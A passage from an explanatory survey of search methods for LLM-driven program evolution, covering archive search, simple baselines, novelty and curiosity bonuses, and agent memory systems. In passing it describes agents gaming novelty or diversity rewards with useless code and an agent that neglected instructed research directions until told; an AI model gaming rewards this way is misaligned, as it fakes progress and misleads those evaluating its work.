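Quality-diversity algorithms apply the same idea to finished solutions, keeping the best one of each kind. AlphaEvolve combines such an archive with a language model whose weights stay fixed. As *TurboEvolve* (2026) describes it, the system starts from one program and writes one descendant per step. The prompt usually includes earlier programs, which the system picks for both score and variety. OpenEvolve also divides the archive into "islands", separate populations that occasionally exchange programs. The Stanford search and TTT-Discover's choice of starting points use the same principle.

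The archive lengthens every prompt, and much of the output repeats earlier work. *TurboEvolve* notes that calls with similar prompts can return near-duplicate programs because no call has access to the others' output. It therefore asks for several distinct programs in one response.

Simpler methods sometimes match or beat archive search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. Plain sampling, which asks for programs independently and keeps the best, matched or beat the archive search ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A method that shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs, without favouring high scores, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a few of these results could easily change.

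Changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search. On one of the nine problems, all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. In the running example, this corresponds to a person changing the design after the searches had found the best program of the original design.

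Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* by counting every token. Each search had 600,000 Claude Sonnet 4.6 tokens, about $4, for each of 40 programming-contest problems. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive (ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1,402 |
| Plain sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
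| One program, revised repeatedly | 36 | 1,458 |
| Fresh starts, six turns each | 54 | 1,560 |
| Revision, restarting from the best program or with a new algorithm | 41 | 1,542 |

Plain sampling did about as well as the archive, and both did clearly worse than fresh starts with a few rounds of revision. Archived programs filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, which left fewer tokens for testing. With twice the tokens, the archive search tested more programs than the method in the last row did with the original budget, but it scored 108 points lower, even under a slightly more lenient scoring rule. So each program it tested also brought less improvement.

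The restarts in the last row did not measurably improve the final scores, although they should have helped most with local optima. When the prompt asked for a substantially different algorithm, the model switched to another family of algorithms 86% of the time, compared with 66% when it continued from the best program.

These results don't settle the question for a program that is already well tuned. Every search began with only the problem statement, so it used much of its budget on early progress, where an archive helps little. Xu and colleagues also wrote their own version of ShinkaEvolve, which was still improving when the larger budget ran out.

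Revision still beat plain sampling when both had more attempts. In the CURIO experiments, Feng and colleagues compared plain sampling with a search that revises programs along independent lines and reuses its history. Each method had 25,600 attempts, and the search did better on all six mathematical problems with both the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models. The comparison equalizes attempts rather than tokens, which favours methods with long prompts.

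*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which concerns software for managing mobile networks, has the same limitation. Each search could make 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving, while plain prompting gained little after its first few proposals.

The ranking of search methods may change with the search budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary searches on five tasks, varying the number of independent runs and the length of each. On one task, the method that looked worst with one run was the best with forty.

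Where a search starts can also decide what it finds. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, gave a language model the same machine-learning task either as one function to fill in or as a pipeline of several. On one Kaggle contest, the best of five pipelines beat 87% of human submissions and the best single function beat 73%. On another, the single function did better, beating 76% of submissions to the pipeline's 55%. Nobody could have known in advance which organization would do better, so restarting from differently organized programs is a sensible precaution.

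### Rewarding novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011) dropped the goal from the search altogether in *Abandoning Objectives*. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Ordinary evolution favoured robots that finished close to the exit, while novelty search favoured robots that finished far from where other robots, including those stored in an archive of past behaviour, had finished.

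In the harder maze, dead ends led close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Evolution that selected robots for closeness to the exit solved it in 3, and evolution with randomly chosen parents solved it in 4, so distance to the exit was no better a guide than chance.

Novelty search needs a way to measure how much behaviours differ, though a rough one may do. Lehman and Stanley's results barely changed when they recorded the robots' finishing positions on a coarse grid, except when the grid was 2 × 2 or 4 × 4. The search also needs limits on where the robots can go. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for ordinary evolution.

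An agent can always write a new program by adding useless code, so a novelty reward in the running example would have to measure something closer to performance, such as how the runtime divides among the functions. Even then, the agent could keep earning the reward with programs that are slow in new ways.

### Why noise attracts a curious learner

A curiosity bonus rewards a learner for events that it predicts badly. The idea is that a learner should visit places it doesn't yet understand, and that the bonus should fade as it learns. Suppose a model predicts an observation as ô, while the observation really averages μ and varies randomly around that average with variance σ². The expected squared error is

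$$\mathbb{E}\left[(o-\hat o)^2\right] = (\mu-\hat o)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Learning shrinks the first term to zero but can't reduce the second, so the bonus eventually disappears in familiar states without noise but stays at σ² in noisy ones. If an agent received this bonus for surprising runtimes and the timer had a standard error of 20 microseconds, timing the same program again would give an average bonus of 400 each time, even after the agent had learned the program's mean runtime. A less reliable timer would make the bonus larger.

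Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents explored a maze containing a television that changed channel at random when they acted. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal. According to the paper, an orderly event is just as unpredictable when the prediction model is weak or lacks relevant information.

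*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews several ways to keep a curious agent from getting stuck on unpredictable noise, such as a noisy television. One rewards the agent for the fall in prediction error over time, which is zero for pure noise. Another ignores everything the agent can't influence, but it fails if the agent has the television's remote control. A third trains several models and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. Given enough data, the models all learn the same average for a noisy event, so their predictions stop differing even though each model still predicts the event badly.

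An exploration bonus may improve results only slightly even when it can handle noise. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested several bonuses in a maze where the agent carried a noisy television with it. Only the study's own method beat PPO without a bonus, scoring 0.90 against 0.85.

### Curiosity and uncertainty in language models

CURIO adds a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover's training. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state from the current state and the token the model has just chosen. The bonus for that token is the prediction error, but it applies only if the token was not the model's most probable one. The bonus carries less weight as training goes on.

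Over three runs per task, CURIO beat TTT-Discover on five of six mathematical problems and tied on the sixth. Most gains were small. The largest was on a matrix construction problem, where a model with 235 billion weights scored 0.785 with TTT-Discover and 0.928 with CURIO. On the denoising data set where TTT-Discover scored 0.647 with the smallest model, CURIO scored 0.717.

Feng and colleagues chose the bonus weight for most tasks by trying several values on those same tasks, so some of the gain may come from tuning. The largest weight they tried gave worse results than no bonus on some tasks.

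The CURIO paper acknowledges that a high prediction error doesn't prove that an idea is new. The predictor also receives only one internal state, while the next state depends on all the text so far, so some of its error may never disappear (the noisy-TV problem). CURIO's programs did vary more than TTT-Discover's, but the measure of variation compares code length, line count and the characters used, which an agent can change without changing its method.

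Riaz and colleagues use disagreement instead. They train five small sets of added weights on top of one fixed model, so that in effect five versions of the model predict every token. The bonus depends on

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is version k's probabilities for the next token, $\bar p$ is their average and H is entropy. If all five versions consider two tokens equally likely, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is zero, because the versions agree that the choice is open. If some are sure of one token and the rest are sure of the other, the second term is zero and the difference is positive.

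The five versions train on the same attempts and would soon become identical, so Riaz and colleagues add a training term that pushes them apart. Without it, disagreement among them fell by a factor of more than 3,000 on a circle-packing problem, and the gain from the method disappeared. The term also makes the bonus harder to interpret, since some of the disagreement may come from it rather than from what the model has yet to learn.

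The method raised the best reward on three of four mathematical problems by 0.2% to 0.4%, and was 0.03% behind on the fourth. Its mix of algorithms also stayed more varied, with an average entropy of 1.42 bits at the end, compared with 0.65 for TTT-Discover. Each problem had only one run, so the gains in reward could be luck, though diversity was higher on all four. The method needs five sets of weights and an extra pass that scores every attempt with all five.

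Both bonuses spread out a search only when the attempts in a group already earn different rewards. Before training, CURIO drops groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. Riaz and colleagues scale their bonus by the size of the group's advantages, which are zero when the rewards are equal.

### Keeping a record of why an edit failed

In the two-edit example, a profiler would show that the packed version is slower because it spends time unpacking numbers, which suggests rewriting the loop. An archive that stores only code and scores omits this explanation.

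*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Engram, a system in which successive agents work on one problem and pass on what they learn. Each agent starts with an empty context, reads a digest of its predecessors' findings, then forms a hypothesis and tests it. Before stopping, it adds its own findings to the digest, including what failed and what to try next. Its code and logs go into an archive that later agents can search.

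One task was to copy data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible within a time limit. In one run, the best plan cost $772. The next agent started to reformulate the task as a mathematical optimization problem, and the cost rose to $1,104. Another attempt also failed. The agent after that kept the formulation, reduced the number of routes to consider, and reached $644. A greedy search would have gone back to the $772 program after the first failure. But the prompt in this run had recommended the optimization approach, so the digest doesn't fully explain why the agents persisted.

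Over ten runs of 100 evaluations each, Engram's best plan cost $662 on average, less than those of OpenEvolve, two other evolutionary systems and an earlier agent. The best solutions from the evolutionary systems all used a single family of route-building heuristics. Karimi and colleagues also removed parts of Engram to see what mattered:

| Version | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | $902 |
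| One agent that summarizes its earlier work | $765 |
| Successive agents that inherit only the best code | $700 |
| Full system | $662 |

Most of the improvement came from starting each agent with an empty context, and the shared record added a smaller gain. On a task about reordering database tables, Engram scored 0.721, OpenEvolve scored 0.714, and the earlier agent scored between them. The budget counted only evaluations. Agents that run experiments and read logs between evaluations may use far more tokens than a system that writes one program per call, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is cheaper.

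Records can also fail unnoticed. In *Organon* (2026), an agent that maintained its own memory built a digest from the first line of each report. That line was always the same preamble, so the memory contained nothing useful until the agent found the fault. An unrelated system, also called *Engram* (2026), guards against false lessons by having its agents write down why a change should work before they test it, and by passing on a lesson only after checking it against further evidence.

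A good record isn't enough to make an agent explore. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions listed several research directions, such as distilling knowledge from a larger model. The agent read the list but kept proposing variations on its most recent success, and it took up several of the neglected directions only after a person told it to. The study attributes this "success-chasing" mainly to the workflow, which accepted a change only if it improved the result, and partly to the model.
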